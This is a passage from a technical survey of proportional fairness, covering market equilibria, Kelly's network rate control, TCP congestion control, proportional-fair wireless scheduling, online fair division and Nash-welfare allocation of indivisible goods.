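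The argument fails if budgets differ, since an agent may envy a bundle it cannot afford. Such envy is acceptable only if the agents' entitlements also differ.

Envy-freeness does not require equal utilities. In the two-link network, the long flow gets 1/3 of each link and each short flow gets 2/3 of one link, so the long flow's rate is half that of a short flow. The long flow does not envy a short flow because it cannot use capacity on only one link. The network is a market like the one above, except that each flow needs equal amounts of every link on its route and so pays the sum of their prices. If each link has a price of 1.5 and each flow has a budget of 1, the long flow can buy a rate of 1/3 and each short flow a rate of 2/3.

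### Computing the allocation for large markets

*Stochastic Online Fisher Markets* (2022) notes that the programme, despite its logarithms, can be solved in polynomial time, with the same complexity as maximising a linear objective. Large markets are still difficult in practice because the programme has one variable for every pair of agent and resource.

Searching over prices needs only one variable per resource. Cole and colleagues derive the *dual* problem, which is to choose prices that minimise

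Σⱼ pⱼ − Σᵢ Bᵢ ln(minⱼ pⱼ/vᵢⱼ).

The slope of this function in the direction of pⱼ is the supply of resource j minus the demand for it. Moving downhill therefore raises the price of any resource in excess demand and lowers the price of any resource left over. The economist Léon Walras described this process in the nineteenth century and called it *tâtonnement*, French for groping.

With linear utilities, this process gets close to the equilibrium but does not settle there. In the two-agent example, the first agent is indifferent between the resources only when resource 1 costs exactly twice as much as resource 2. If the price ratio is slightly higher, the agent spends everything on resource 2, and total demand is about 0.75 for resource 1 and 1.5 for resource 2. If the ratio is slightly lower, the agent spends everything on resource 1, and total demand is about 1.5 for resource 1 and 0 for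 resource 2. Every small price change therefore overshoots. Even at the right prices, supply equals demand only if the first agent happens to split its spending correctly.

Chen, Jiang and So (2025), in *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium*, get around this by smoothing the jumps in demand, so that agents spread their spending over resources of nearly equal value. They also adjust prices using a prediction of future excess supply instead of the current excess. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this reduces the number of steps needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε to about 1/√ε. Making the error a hundred times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many steps, instead of a hundred times as many. Once the prices are close enough, a separate procedure computes the exact equilibrium prices. In their experiments, the method took about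 a quarter as many steps as competing algorithms to reach approximate prices, and the exact version ran 10 to 100 times faster than a standard solver.

Other recent work keeps the full set of variables and relies on graphics processors. *PDHCG* (2025) avoids factorising large matrices, the step that limits older solvers on big markets. *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (2026) compares a solver of this type with six others and runs it on up to eight graphics processors at once. In its test markets, buyers value unspent money and can stop buying when they find prices too high. This suits advertising auctions, but the solution is then no longer simply a proportionally fair division of the goods.

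### Kelly's decomposition

All these methods assume that somebody can collect the agents' valuations. Kelly's work on networks dropped that assumption. Each user r has a concave utility function Uᵣ(xᵣ) of its own rate, known only to that user, and the goal is to maximise the sum of these utilities within the capacities of the links. Call this the system problem. Kelly split it into two kinds of smaller problem:

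- Each user sees a price λᵣ per unit of rate and decides how much to pay. It chooses the payment wᵣ that maximises Uᵣ(wᵣ/λᵣ) − wᵣ.
- The network sees the payments but no utility functions. It chooses feasible rates that maximise Σᵣ wᵣ ln xᵣ, which is weighted proportional fairness.

Kelly proved that some set of prices, payments and rates solves all these problems at once, with wᵣ = λᵣxᵣ, and that the resulting rates also solve the system problem. A user stops raising its payment when its marginal utility U′ᵣ(xᵣ) equals the price λᵣ. In the network's solution, this price, wᵣ/xᵣ, equals the sum of the shadow prices of the links on the user's route. So U′ᵣ(xᵣ) equals that sum, which is the condition for an optimum of the system problem.

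So the network can always allocate by weighted proportional fairness, whatever utility functions its users have. Massoulié points out that this is the original rationale for the criterion. A user with utility ln x pays 1 at any price, so if every user has this utility, the result is ordinary proportional fairness. If every user in the two-link network instead has utility −1/x, which corresponds to α = 2 in the alpha-fair family, the equilibrium price is about 2.91 per link. The long flow then pays about 2.41, and each short flow pays about 1.71. With those payments as weights, the proportionally fair rates are 0.41 for the long flow and 0.59 for each short flow, which is the α = 2 allocation.

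The theorem needs care when a user's rate is zero. If wᵣ and xᵣ are both zero, wᵣ = λᵣxᵣ holds for any λᵣ. The price could then be set high enough to exclude the user, and every equation would appear to hold even if admitting the user would raise total utility. Requiring λᵣ to equal the sum of the link prices on the route rules out this false solution. Kelly's *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* avoids the case by assuming that marginal utility grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so every user buys some capacity.

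The decomposition also assumes that users ignore the effect of their own payments on the price. Kelly considers this reasonable when there are many users. It is less plausible when a few large users share a link.

### The rate-control equation

The network problem still requires someone to solve it, and no single computer knows all the routes and loads on the internet. *Rate control in communication networks* showed that the users can solve it together by adjusting their own rates. User r follows

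dxᵣ/dt = κᵣ (wᵣ − xᵣ Σⱼ μⱼ), with μⱼ = pⱼ(yⱼ),

where the sum covers the links on the user's route and yⱼ is the total rate through link j.

The left side is how fast the user's rate changes. On the right, the positive *gain* κᵣ sets how strongly the user reacts, and the weight wᵣ produces a steady increase. The price μⱼ is an increasing function pⱼ of the load on link j, and the link can signal it by marking a proportion μⱼ of the packets passing through. The product xᵣ Σⱼ μⱼ is then roughly the number of marks the user receives per unit of time. The user raises its rate when this number is below wᵣ and lowers it when the number is above wᵣ. The user doesn't need to know how many others share its links, or even which links it uses.

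The rates stop changing when xᵣ = wᵣ/Σⱼ μⱼ. To prove that they reach this point from any positive starting rates, the paper uses a *Lyapunov function*, a single quantity that always moves in one direction as the system runs. Here it is

F(x) = Σᵣ wᵣ ln xᵣ − Σⱼ Cⱼ(yⱼ),

where Cⱼ(yⱼ) is the area under the price function pⱼ from zero to the current load. The first sum is the weighted proportional fairness objective, and the second is a congestion cost. The slope of F with respect to xᵣ is wᵣ/xᵣ − Σⱼ μⱼ, which is the bracket in the rate equation divided by xᵣ. Multiplying each slope by the speed of the corresponding rate gives

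dF/dt = Σᵣ (κᵣ/xᵣ)(wᵣ − xᵣ Σⱼ μⱼ)².

Every term is a square times a positive number, so F rises whenever any rate is changing. F is strictly concave and has a single maximum, so the rates converge to it. The gains affect the speed and path of convergence but not the limit.

In the two-link network, let all weights and gains be 1 and suppose a full link has a price of 1.5. At the max-min allocation, where every rate is 1/2, the long flow's rate changes at speed 1 − ½ × 3 = −0.5 and each short flow's at 1 − ½ × 1.5 = +0.25, so the long flow slows down and the short ones speed up. The rates stop changing when the long flow's is 1/3 and each short flow's is 2/3. A price of 1.5 cannot be the proportion of packets a link marks, but dividing all the weights by ten lowers the price to 0.15. The links then mark 15% of packets, and every flow receives 0.1 marks per unit of time.

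The equation contains no hard capacity limit, only a price that rises with load, so the price function has to be chosen well. The two links would settle at 122% of capacity if the price equalled the load, and at 104% if it were the ninth power of the load. In both cases, the long flow would still get half the rate of a short one. *Optimization Flow Control—I* (Low and Lapsley, 1999) therefore describes Kelly's algorithm as solving a relaxation of the network problem.

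### Adjusting prices instead of rates

In the version above, users change their rates gradually and links compute prices immediately. The *dual algorithm* reverses these roles. Each user immediately sets its rate to wᵣ/Σⱼ μⱼ, and each link gradually adjusts its price in response to the difference between demand and supply, as in tâtonnement. Kelly (2003) notes in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* that both algorithms converge to the same point.

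Low and Lapsley's algorithm is a version with hard capacities. At each step, a link raises its price by a fixed multiple γ of the demand above its capacity, or lowers it by γ times the unused capacity, but never below zero. With logarithmic utilities, if both links in the two-link network charge the same price p, the demand on each is 1.5/p. With γ = 0.5 and a starting price of 1, the price rises to 1.25, 1.35 and then 1.41, and converges to 1.5.

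They proved that the rates converge to the optimum if γ is small enough. The safe value shrinks as the longest route gets longer and as more users share the busiest link. If the step is too large, the prices oscillate. With γ = 4 in the two-link network, a price of 1.4 goes to 1.69, then 1.25, then 2.06, each time further from 1.5. They also proved convergence when users and links act at different times on outdated information, provided the gaps between updates are bounded.

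With linear utilities, continuous price adjustment would bring back the jumps in demand described above. When utility is the logarithm of a single rate, demand changes smoothly with price, so simple price adjustment works better for data rates than for markets in substitutable goods.

Prices can arise without anyone setting them. Walton (2009), in *Proportional Fairness and Its Relationship with Multi-Class Queueing Networks*, studied networks whose queues serve packets without regard to their routes, with a fixed number of packets on each route. He gave the first rigorous proof that such networks approach the proportionally fair allocation as the number of packets grows. In the two-link network, his formula gives the long flow a throughput of 1/4 if each flow has one packet in transit, 10/31 ≈ 0.32 if each has ten, and 1/3 in the limit. Waiting time acts as the price. With 100 packets per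 flow, each queue holds about 150 packets and takes about 150 units of time to clear, so the long flow, which crosses both queues, waits twice as long as a short one and gets half the throughput.

### Delay and noise

The convergence proof for the rate-control equation assumes that users learn about congestion instantly. In reality a user reacts to the load as it was some time ago. Suppose that u is a small deviation from the stable point, that users correct it at rate k, and that their information is T old. Then

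du/dt = −k u(t − T).

If kT is below π/2, about 1.57, the deviation dies out. At π/2, the equation has the solution u = sin(πt/2T), which oscillates steadily with period 4T. Feedback about an excess arrives after the excess has disappeared, so the correction creates a shortage. Above π/2, the oscillations grow.

For networks with many links and different delays, Kelly (2003) reports a stability condition, due to Vinnicombe, that each user can check for itself. Suppose each user enlarges its *window*, the number of packets sent but not yet acknowledged, by a fixed amount a for each acknowledgement without a mark. The network is stable near its equilibrium if every user has a < π/(2β), where β measures how steeply prices rise with load. The condition doesn't depend on the round-trip time, because acknowledgements return more slowly on long routes, which slows the adjustment. The ninth-power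 price above keeps links much closer to capacity than the linear one, but it makes the limit on a nine times lower.

Longer queues add to the delay, and their effect on stability is hard to reason about. Kelly first argued that full buffers would help stabilise the internet's existing protocol by lengthening users' windows. He withdrew the argument in the corrected version of the paper, after Srikant pointed out that it relied on an unrealistic relation between load and packet loss. With a more realistic relation, longer windows make the stability condition harder to meet.

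Marks also arrive at random, so rates fluctuate even without delay. The size of the fluctuations depends mainly on how sharply users cut their rates after a mark. If each mark reduces a user's window by a fraction b, and the user takes up only a small part of each link, the standard deviation of its rate is about √(b/2) times its average rate. This is about 50% of the average if each mark halves the window, and about 10% if each mark cuts it by 2%.

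### How far real TCP is from proportional fairness

Most internet traffic in the period of this research ran under TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, with an algorithm by Van Jacobson. It raises the window by about one packet per round trip and halves it when a packet is lost. This resembles the rate-control equation, with lost packets in place of marks, but the equilibrium is different. If a fraction λ of packets is lost and the round trip takes time T, Kelly's model gives a rate of

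x = (1/T) √(2(1 − λ)/λ).

For small losses, TCP's rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the price, rather than to the price itself. This corresponds to α = 2 with a weight proportional to 1/T². Compared with proportional fairness, the square root gives long routes a higher rate, but the weight reduces it if their round trips take longer. In the two-link network with equal round-trip times, TCP gives the long flow about 0.41, more than the proportionally fair 1/3. If the long flow's round trip takes twice as long, its rate drops to about 0.26.

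The bias against long round trips can also distort how companies build networks. Kelly compares two places for a cache, a server that stores copies of popular files. Users reach the first over two short congested links, and the second over a short congested link and a long uncongested one. Downloads from the first use twice as much of the scarce capacity, but are faster when the long link's round-trip time is more than about 2.5 times a short link's. Operators who put caches where downloads are fastest would therefore overload short links and neglect long ones.

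Kelly's analysis also indicates how to remove the gap. In his family of algorithms, the window grows by a × windowⁿ per acknowledgement and shrinks by b × windowᵐ per congestion signal, and the equilibrium is approximately alpha-fair with α = m − n. Jacobson's algorithm has n = −1 and m = 1. Stability under delay favours n = 0, because the permitted reaction then doesn't depend on the window size. Predictable fluctuations favour m = 1, because they then stay in proportion to the rate. Together these give α = 1, which is proportional fairness, although neither consideration concerns fairness. Removing the remaining dependence on round-trip time is harder, because a large a on long routes risks oscillation and a large b on short routes makes rates noisy. Kelly therefore describes a compromise that adjusts one parameter on short routes and the other on long ones.

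TCP Vegas, another variant, already has a proportionally fair equilibrium. It estimates the queueing delay along its route and sets its rate in inverse proportion to that delay, so delay serves as the price. However, Kelly's condition guarantees stability only if queueing delay is at least 2/π (about 64%) of the round-trip time for each full link on the route. A network designed for short queues would not meet that condition.

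The results so far assume a fixed set of users. Shakkottai and Srikant (2007) stress in *Network Optimization and Control* that flows also arrive and depart, so their number is not obviously bounded. Massoulié models flows that arrive at random, each with a file to send, and leave once it is sent. He proved that proportional fairness keeps the number of unfinished transfers from growing without limit if the average load is strictly within the network's capacity. His proof covers a much wider range of file-size distributions than earlier work did. Under the simplest distribution, every alpha-fair rule with α above zero has the same property, so this result is a reason to trust proportional fairness but not to prefer it to max-min fairness.

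## Allocating time slots and goods as they arrive

The methods of the previous section divide a capacity that stays the same over time. A mobile phone base station has a harder problem because it must assign each slot of transmission time immediately, and the rates its users could reach change from slot to slot. A food bank that receives perishable donations must also allocate them before it knows what will come next. The same simple rule suits both: at each step, serve the agent whose current value, divided by its average so far, is largest.

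### The scheduler's rule

Kushner and Whiting (2002), in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*, credit the rule to David Tse. Qualcomm used it in its High Data Rate system, which transmits to one user at a time in slots of 1.67 milliseconds. Each phone reports the rate rᵢ that its channel can support in the next slot. The base station keeps a running average θᵢ of the data each user has received per slot, and transmits to the user with the largest ratio rᵢ/θᵢ. It then updates every user's average:

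θᵢ ← (1 − ε)θᵢ + εrᵢ for the user it served, and θᵢ ← (1 − ε)θᵢ for everyone else.

The small number ε sets how quickly old slots lose their influence, and 1/ε is roughly the length of the averaging window in slots.

The rule is a gradient step on the sum of logarithms. Take each user's utility to be its average θᵢ, with zero at receiving nothing. Since the derivative of ln θᵢ is 1/θᵢ, serving user j changes Σᵢ ln θᵢ by about

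ε(rⱼ/θⱼ − N),

where N is the number of users. Every user's average decays by a fraction ε in each slot, which accounts for the −N, and the served user's percentage gain has to make up for it. Only rⱼ/θⱼ depends on the station's choice, so choosing the largest ratio raises the sum of logarithms fastest.

A long window gives a steadier average but reacts slowly when a user moves. Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, base its length on the delay the application can tolerate, because a longer window also lets the station wait longer for a user's channel to reach a high peak. Their simulations used 1.67 seconds. Kushner and Whiting used ε = 0.0001, or about ten seconds at 1,000 slots per second.

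A new user whose average starts at zero has an infinite ratio and takes slots even when its channel is poor, so Kushner and Whiting recommend starting the average at an estimate of its eventual value. They also add a small constant to each average in the denominator to avoid division by zero.

### Two users at rates 2 and 1

Suppose user A can always receive at rate 2 and user B at rate 1. Let ε = 0.1, so the window is about ten slots, and start both averages at 0.5.

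| Slot | A's average | B's average | A's ratio | B's ratio | User served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 4.00 | 2.00 | A |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.450 | 3.08 | 2.22 | A |
| 3 | 0.785 | 0.405 | 2.55 | 2.47 | A |
| 4 | 0.907 | 0.365 | 2.21 | 2.74 | B |
| 5 | 0.816 | 0.428 | 2.45 | 2.34 | A |
| 6 | 0.934 | 0.385 | 2.14 | 2.60 | B |

A gets the first three slots because its average starts low relative to its rate. After that the users alternate, and their averages settle around 1 for A and 0.5 for B. A receives twice as much data as B in the same amount of time.

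Proportional fairness gives users equal time whenever their rates are constant. A user with rate bᵢ that gets a fraction Pᵢ of the slots has an average of bᵢPᵢ, so its ratio is bᵢ/(bᵢPᵢ) = 1/Pᵢ. The rate cancels, so the ratios are equal only when users get equal shares of time. Liew and Zhang, in *Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks*, derive this for any number of users on one channel and call airtime the "currency of fairness". They argue that equal airtime protects fast users from slow ones. Max-min fairness would give both users an average of 2/3 here, by giving B two thirds of the time. If B's rate then fell to 0.1, max-min fairness would reduce A's average to about 0.095, whereas equal airtime would keep it at 1.

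With several channels, the problem becomes the market of the previous section, so users spend equal amounts at the channels' shadow prices instead of getting equal airtime. In an example from Liew and Zhang, one user has rates of 1 and 2 on two channels, and the other has rates of 1 and 3. The shadow price of channel 2 is twice that of channel 1, and the first user gets 1.25 channels' worth of airtime while the second gets 0.75.

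### How fluctuating channels help both users

When rates are constant, the station could alternate between the two users instead of using the rule. The rule does better than a fixed rotation when channels fluctuate, because it tends to serve each user when that user's channel is unusually good.

Kushner and Whiting calculated the gain under Rayleigh fading, a standard model of how a radio signal varies as its reflections reinforce or cancel each other. If a user's rate is proportional to its signal strength relative to noise, the rate follows an exponential distribution. With independent channels, the running averages settle in proportion to the users' mean rates, so the station serves whoever has the highest rate relative to their own mean. With two users, each gets half the slots. The larger of two independent exponential variables with mean 1 averages 1.5, so each user receives 1.5/2 =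 3/4 of its mean rate, compared with half under a fixed rota.

In the simulated case, the two users have mean rates of 572 and 128 bits per slot. The rule gives them 429 and 96 bits per slot, while a rota would give them 286 and 64. With N users, each gets a fraction (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N of its mean rate. For ten users, this is about 29%, compared with 10% under a rota.

The gain depends on how much the channels vary within the averaging window. In simulations by Viswanath and colleagues, adding users to a cell raised total throughput more steeply when the users were walking than when they were stationary. For places where channels barely change, they proposed transmitting the same signal from several antennas while varying the power and phase of each. This creates fluctuations that the scheduler can exploit without any change to the phones.

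### When the averages converge

Kushner and Whiting proved that, under fairly weak conditions, taking the step that raises the sum of logarithms fastest in each slot leads to the best long-run averages, even though the available rates are random and the station can serve only one user at a time. The rates must be bounded, with a bounded probability density and long-run averages that converge, and a user with a very low average must have some chance of getting a slot. The rates may be correlated over time and between users.

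For small ε, the averages then closely follow the differential equation

dθᵢ/dt = hᵢ(θ) − θᵢ,

where hᵢ(θ) is the data user i would receive per slot, on average, if the station kept using the averages θ to choose. Raising another user's average makes that user less likely to win, so it can only increase hᵢ. From this property and the form of the rule, Kushner and Whiting proved that the equation has a single resting point, which it approaches from any start. No other way of assigning slots from the same information leads to different long-run averages with an equal or larger sum of logarithms.

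If the station weights all past slots equally, the averages converge to the resting point. With a fixed ε, they take on the order of 1/ε slots to get near it and then keep fluctuating around it, with smaller fluctuations for smaller ε. Kushner and Whiting still prefer discounting old slots, because otherwise a few unlucky slots at the beginning can distort the averages for a long time.

Stolyar (2005), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of the Gradient Scheduling Algorithm*, proved a similar result for any concave function of the users' long-run rates, including alpha-fair objectives. His model lets a station serve several users at once and choose from a discrete set of options, and it assumes that every user always has data waiting. Kushner and Whiting extended their result to data that arrives at random, but their model uses finite buffers that discard any overflow, so the extension doesn't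 guarantee that a user's data gets through.

### The same rule with budgets

Gao, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2021), in *Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division*, reached the scheduler's rule from the theory of markets. Items arrive one at a time, and each must go to one of n buyers. Buyer i has a budget Bᵢ per item, which can be a token amount that expresses its entitlement. Their algorithm, PACE (Pacing According to Current Estimated utility), repeats four steps:

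1. Each buyer sees its value vᵢ for the new item and bids βᵢvᵢ, where βᵢ is its *pacing multiplier*.
2. The highest bidder receives the whole item and pays its bid.
3. Every buyer updates ūᵢ, its average utility per item so far.
4. Every buyer sets βᵢ = Bᵢ/ūᵢ, within fixed limits.

Within those limits, the item goes to the buyer with the largest Bᵢvᵢ/ūᵢ. When budgets are equal, this is the scheduler's rule with the average taken over all past items.

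The multipliers come from the dual of the Eisenberg–Gale programme. With one multiplier per buyer, the dual is to minimise

E[maxᵢ βᵢvᵢ] − Σᵢ Bᵢ ln βᵢ,

where the first term is the expected price of an item. Its slope with respect to βᵢ is the average value that buyer i gets from the items it wins. PACE replaces this unknown slope with the observed average ūᵢ, and minimising ūᵢβᵢ − Bᵢ ln βᵢ then gives βᵢ = Bᵢ/ūᵢ. No step size needs tuning, and each buyer has to store only its multiplier and its average.

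Gao and colleagues assumed that the items are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution and that values are bounded. After t items, the expected squared distance between the buyers' average utilities and the equilibrium utilities is at most of order (log t)/t, so the typical error shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The constant grows at least as fast as n⁴, which would make the bound useless for large markets, but convergence was much faster in experiments. In three markets with between 100 and 2,876 buyers, most quantities were within 5% of equilibrium on average after ten items per buyer. Spending took longer to converge than utility, which matters only if buyers spend real money, as advertisers do, rather than tokens.

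Setting the fixed limits on the multipliers requires some prior knowledge of the buyers' values. In *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees*, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2024) removed the limits and kept the convergence rate of about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. They also let the distribution of items drift or follow a cycle, and found that the error bound grows gradually as the distribution departs further from a fixed one. In one of their applications, a platform recommends each blood donor to the compatible hospital whose total service so far would rise by the largest percentage.

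### Arrivals that follow no pattern

Past averages are a poor guide when future items may differ from earlier ones. In the worst case, an adversary chooses each item after seeing how the algorithm allocated the earlier ones. The usual measure of performance is the *competitive ratio*, the largest factor by which the best Nash welfare achievable in hindsight can exceed the algorithm's.

Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues proved in *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (2020) that without information about future values, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly than the smaller of the number of agents N and the number of items T. Splitting every item equally already guarantees a ratio of N, so more sophisticated algorithms can do hardly any better.

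An example with N agents and N divisible items shows why. Everyone values the first item at a large number K. The agent that receives the smallest share of it, at most 1/N, has no use for any later item. The remaining agents all value the second item at K², the one with the smallest share again drops out, and so on. Nearly all of an agent's possible utility comes from the last item it wants. In hindsight, each item could have gone whole to the agent about to drop out. Instead, the first agent to drop out got at most 1/N of its item, the second at most about 1/(N − 1), and the last a whole item. The geometric mean of these losses is a factor of about 4.5 for ten agents and grows in proportion to N.

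The ratio rule also does badly on such inputs. *Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input* (2023) reports unbounded envy and a competitive ratio of order T, but only when an agent's largest and smallest non-zero values differ by an exponential factor. If the smallest is at least δ times the largest, Yang and colleagues guarantee a ratio of order log(1/δ), however many items arrive. This condition is plausible for data rates or food deliveries, but less so when a rare item is worth more than everything else combined.

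### What predictions of total value buy

In the example with agents who drop out, it would help to know each agent's total value for all the items. The first agent's total is K, which would show that only the first item is worth anything to that agent. Banerjee and colleagues assume only a prediction Ṽᵢ of each agent's total. Their *Set-Aside Greedy* algorithm splits half of every item equally. It allocates the other half by the ratio rule, but divides each agent's value by a promised utility, which is Ṽᵢ/(2N) plus whatever the agent has gained from the greedy half so far. If the prediction is right, the agent eventually receives Ṽᵢ/(2N) from the equal split. Including this amount in the divisor stops the rule from giving items to agents who hardly value them, merely because those agents have received nothing yet.

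*The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2025) has a short proof that this approach works when the totals are known. Scale every agent's total value to 1 and credit each of the n agents with a utility of 1/n at the start. Let Uᵢ be agent i's final utility under the ratio rule, including the credit, and let Wᵢ be its utility under any other allocation. Each small piece of an item raises Σᵢ ln Uᵢ by the winner's ratio of value to utility. That is at least the ratio of whichever agent would get the piece under the other allocation, and an agent's ratio for a given piece is lowest when measured against its final utility. Adding up all the pieces gives

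Σᵢ Wᵢ/Uᵢ ≤ Σᵢ ln(nUᵢ) ≤ n ln(n + 1),

where the last step holds because no Uᵢ exceeds 1 + 1/n. The average ratio of new to old utility is therefore at most ln(n + 1). Providing the credit takes half of every item, which doubles the bound. For 100 agents, it is about 9.2, against 100 for an equal split. The bound limits the largest total proportional gain as well as the loss of Nash welfare.

Predictions need not be accurate. Suppose each Ṽᵢ is at most cᵢ times too high or dᵢ times too low. Banerjee and colleagues' bound on the competitive ratio is

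(∏ᵢ cᵢ)^(1/N) × min{log(2N) + (1/N) Σᵢ log dᵢ, log(2T) + log maxᵢ dᵢ}.

A planner who is unsure of the agents' totals should guess low. If every estimate is ten times too high, the bound is ten times larger, but if every estimate is ten times too low, the bound increases only by log 10. The greedy half gives too little to an overestimated agent because its calculation includes value that the agent will never get from the equal split. An underestimated agent only appears to have less than it does.

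Even with exact totals, no algorithm can do much better than this, because Banerjee and colleagues proved that a ratio of order (log N)^(1−η) is impossible for any constant η > 0. Max-min fairness is much harder to approximate online, since its ratio must grow at least as fast as √N even with exact totals. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* gives guarantees without predictions, but they depend on limits to how much the agents' total values can differ.

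The equal split protects agents against extreme values but gives them less when arrivals are benign. If two agents want entirely different items, the ratio rule soon gives each agent everything it wants, while Set-Aside Greedy with accurate predictions gives each only three quarters of what it wants. With many agents, that share falls towards a half. Yang and colleagues make this objection to set-aside methods, and it favours the plain ratio rule wherever extreme values are unlikely.

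Predictions also help with public goods, such as parks, which benefit many agents at once. *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting where one good arrives in each of T rounds and the planner invests between 0 and 1 in it, up to a total budget B. The measure is again the largest average ratio of new to old utility.

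Without predictions, no algorithm can keep this ratio below order T/B, even for a single agent. Suppose the budget is 1 and each good is worth far more than the one before. Some round must receive at most 1/T of the budget, and if nothing valuable arrives afterwards, the agent gets only about 1/T of what it could have had. With predictions of the agents' totals accurate to within a constant factor, the achievable ratio falls to order log(T/B), which is the best possible. If L goods arrive in each round, the achievable ratio is of order log(min(N, L) × T/B).

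When each agent either likes or dislikes each good and the budget is 1, the best achievable ratio is of order log N. Even exact predictions of agents' totals don't improve that order, because the planner can't tell from them whether later goods will appeal to the same agents or to different ones.

### Learned schedulers against the ratio rule

Wireless researchers use machine learning to look for schedulers that improve on the ratio rule. *ALLSTaR* (2025) used large language models to turn scheduling algorithms from the research literature into working code, and tested them with five user devices. Most gave the devices average throughputs similar to the ratio rule's. One that always served the device with the best channel starved some devices in every run. Packet delays under bursty traffic differed much more between schedulers than throughputs did. There may therefore be more room to improve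 delay, which the sum of log throughputs doesn't measure.

Another approach generalises the rule to serve the user with the largest rᵢ^β/θᵢ^α and learns the exponents. With β = 1, this is the gradient rule for alpha-fairness. *SCAR* (2025), a system for connected vehicles, uses a learned controller to adjust both exponents at every scheduling interval. The controller's reward depends on whether the distribution of users' throughputs meets an industry fairness requirement. That target differs from proportional fairness, and the convergence results above do not cover exponents that keep changing.

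*Hierarchical Cooperative MARL for Joint Downlink PRB and Power Allocation* (2026) trains two cooperating controllers for a simulated 5G network. One assigns blocks of time and frequency to users, and the other sets transmission power. Compared with the ratio rule, learning only the assignment raised mean cell throughput by 1.73%, and learning only the power control raised it by 2.77%. With both controllers, the 10th percentile of cell throughput rose 19%, from 63.87 to 76.14 Mb/s. The median of Jain's fairness index, which equals 1 when all users have the same throughput, fell slightly from 0.9337 to 0.9248.

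Part of this gain comes from controlling power, which the ratio rule doesn't attempt. The 10th percentile also describes cells with low total throughput, not the worst-served users within a cell. Jain's index measures equality, not proportional fairness. In the earlier example with rates 2 and 1, the proportionally fair averages of 1 and 0.5 score 0.9, while the max-min allocation scores 1. An allocation can therefore have a lower index but a higher sum of log throughputs. Comparing those sums would test more directly whether the learned controllers beat the scheduler on the scheduler's own objective.

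## Allocating goods that cannot be split

A single time slot or food delivery is a small part of what an agent receives in total, so a scheduler can give each one to a single agent and still come close to proportional fairness in the long run. An estate with one house and a few paintings has too few goods for this kind of averaging. With few indivisible goods, the achievable utilities are a few separate points instead of a convex set, and a proportionally fair allocation may not exist.

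### When every allocation fails the test

Suppose two agents have only two possible outcomes, with utilities (2, 2) and (1, 5). Switching from the first outcome to the second lowers the first agent's utility by 50% and raises the second agent's by 150%, so the proportional changes sum to +1. Switching back raises the first agent's utility by 100% and lowers the second agent's by 60%, for a sum of +0.4. Neither outcome is proportionally fair under Kelly's test, because switching to the other gives a positive sum.

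The usual substitute is the outcome with the largest Nash welfare, which always exists. Here it is (1, 5), whose product of utilities is 5 rather than 4. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) relate the two criteria in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*. Both criteria use the ratio of each agent's current utility to its utility under some alternative. Kelly's condition requires the harmonic mean of these ratios to be at least 1 for every alternative. Maximising Nash welfare requires only that their geometric mean be at least 1, which is a weaker condition because the geometric mean is never smaller than the harmonic mean. Among all conditions of this form, the geometric-mean condition is the strictest one that at least one allocation is always guaranteed to satisfy.

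An allocation that maximizes the product of utilities can still be far from proportionally fair. If the only possible utilities for two agents are (1, 1) and (9, 0.1), the first pair has the larger product, although switching to the second would raise one agent's utility by 800% and lower the other's by 90%.

### Envy-freeness up to one good

With divisible goods and equal budgets, a proportionally fair allocation leaves no envy. With one painting and two admirers, somebody is bound to envy. A weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1), allows agent i to envy agent j only if removing some single good from j's bundle would end the envy. Write Aᵢ for agent i's bundle and vᵢ for its valuation. For every i and every j with a non-empty bundle, some good g in Aⱼ must satisfy

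vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g).

EF1 alone is easy to achieve when valuations are *additive*, meaning a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values. The agents can take turns in a fixed order, each picking its favourite remaining good. From its first pick onward, an agent likes each good it picks at least as much as any good the others take before its next turn. Only goods taken before its first pick can cause envy, and each other agent has at most one of those. But this procedure gives everyone about the same number of goods, even if one agent would trade a single good for several, so it can be Pareto inefficient.

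Caragiannis and colleagues proved that under additive valuations, every allocation with the largest Nash welfare is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. Pareto efficiency is immediate, since making one agent better off and none worse off would raise the product. For EF1, suppose the largest product is positive, but agent i envies agent j even after the removal of any single good. Among the goods in j's bundle that i values, let g be the one with the smallest ratio vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g), so that j gives up as little as possible per unit of value to i. The smallest ratio cannot exceed the ratio of the totals:

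vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g) ≤ vⱼ(Aⱼ)/vᵢ(Aⱼ).

Since i still envies j without g, we also have vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) < vᵢ(Aⱼ). Multiplying the two inequalities gives

vⱼ(g) [vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)] < vᵢ(g) vⱼ(Aⱼ).

Now move g from j to i. The product of their two utilities changes by

vᵢ(g) vⱼ(Aⱼ) − vⱼ(g) [vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)],

which is positive by the previous line. So the original product was not the largest, a contradiction.

The term vᵢ(g) appears in the square brackets because the good is transferred whole. Under Kelly's condition, i's percentage gain from any good in j's bundle cannot exceed j's percentage loss, so vᵢ(g)/vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ vⱼ(g)/vⱼ(Aⱼ). Summing over j's goods gives vᵢ(Aⱼ) ≤ vᵢ(Aᵢ), so i does not envy j at all.

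### Examples with three and four goods

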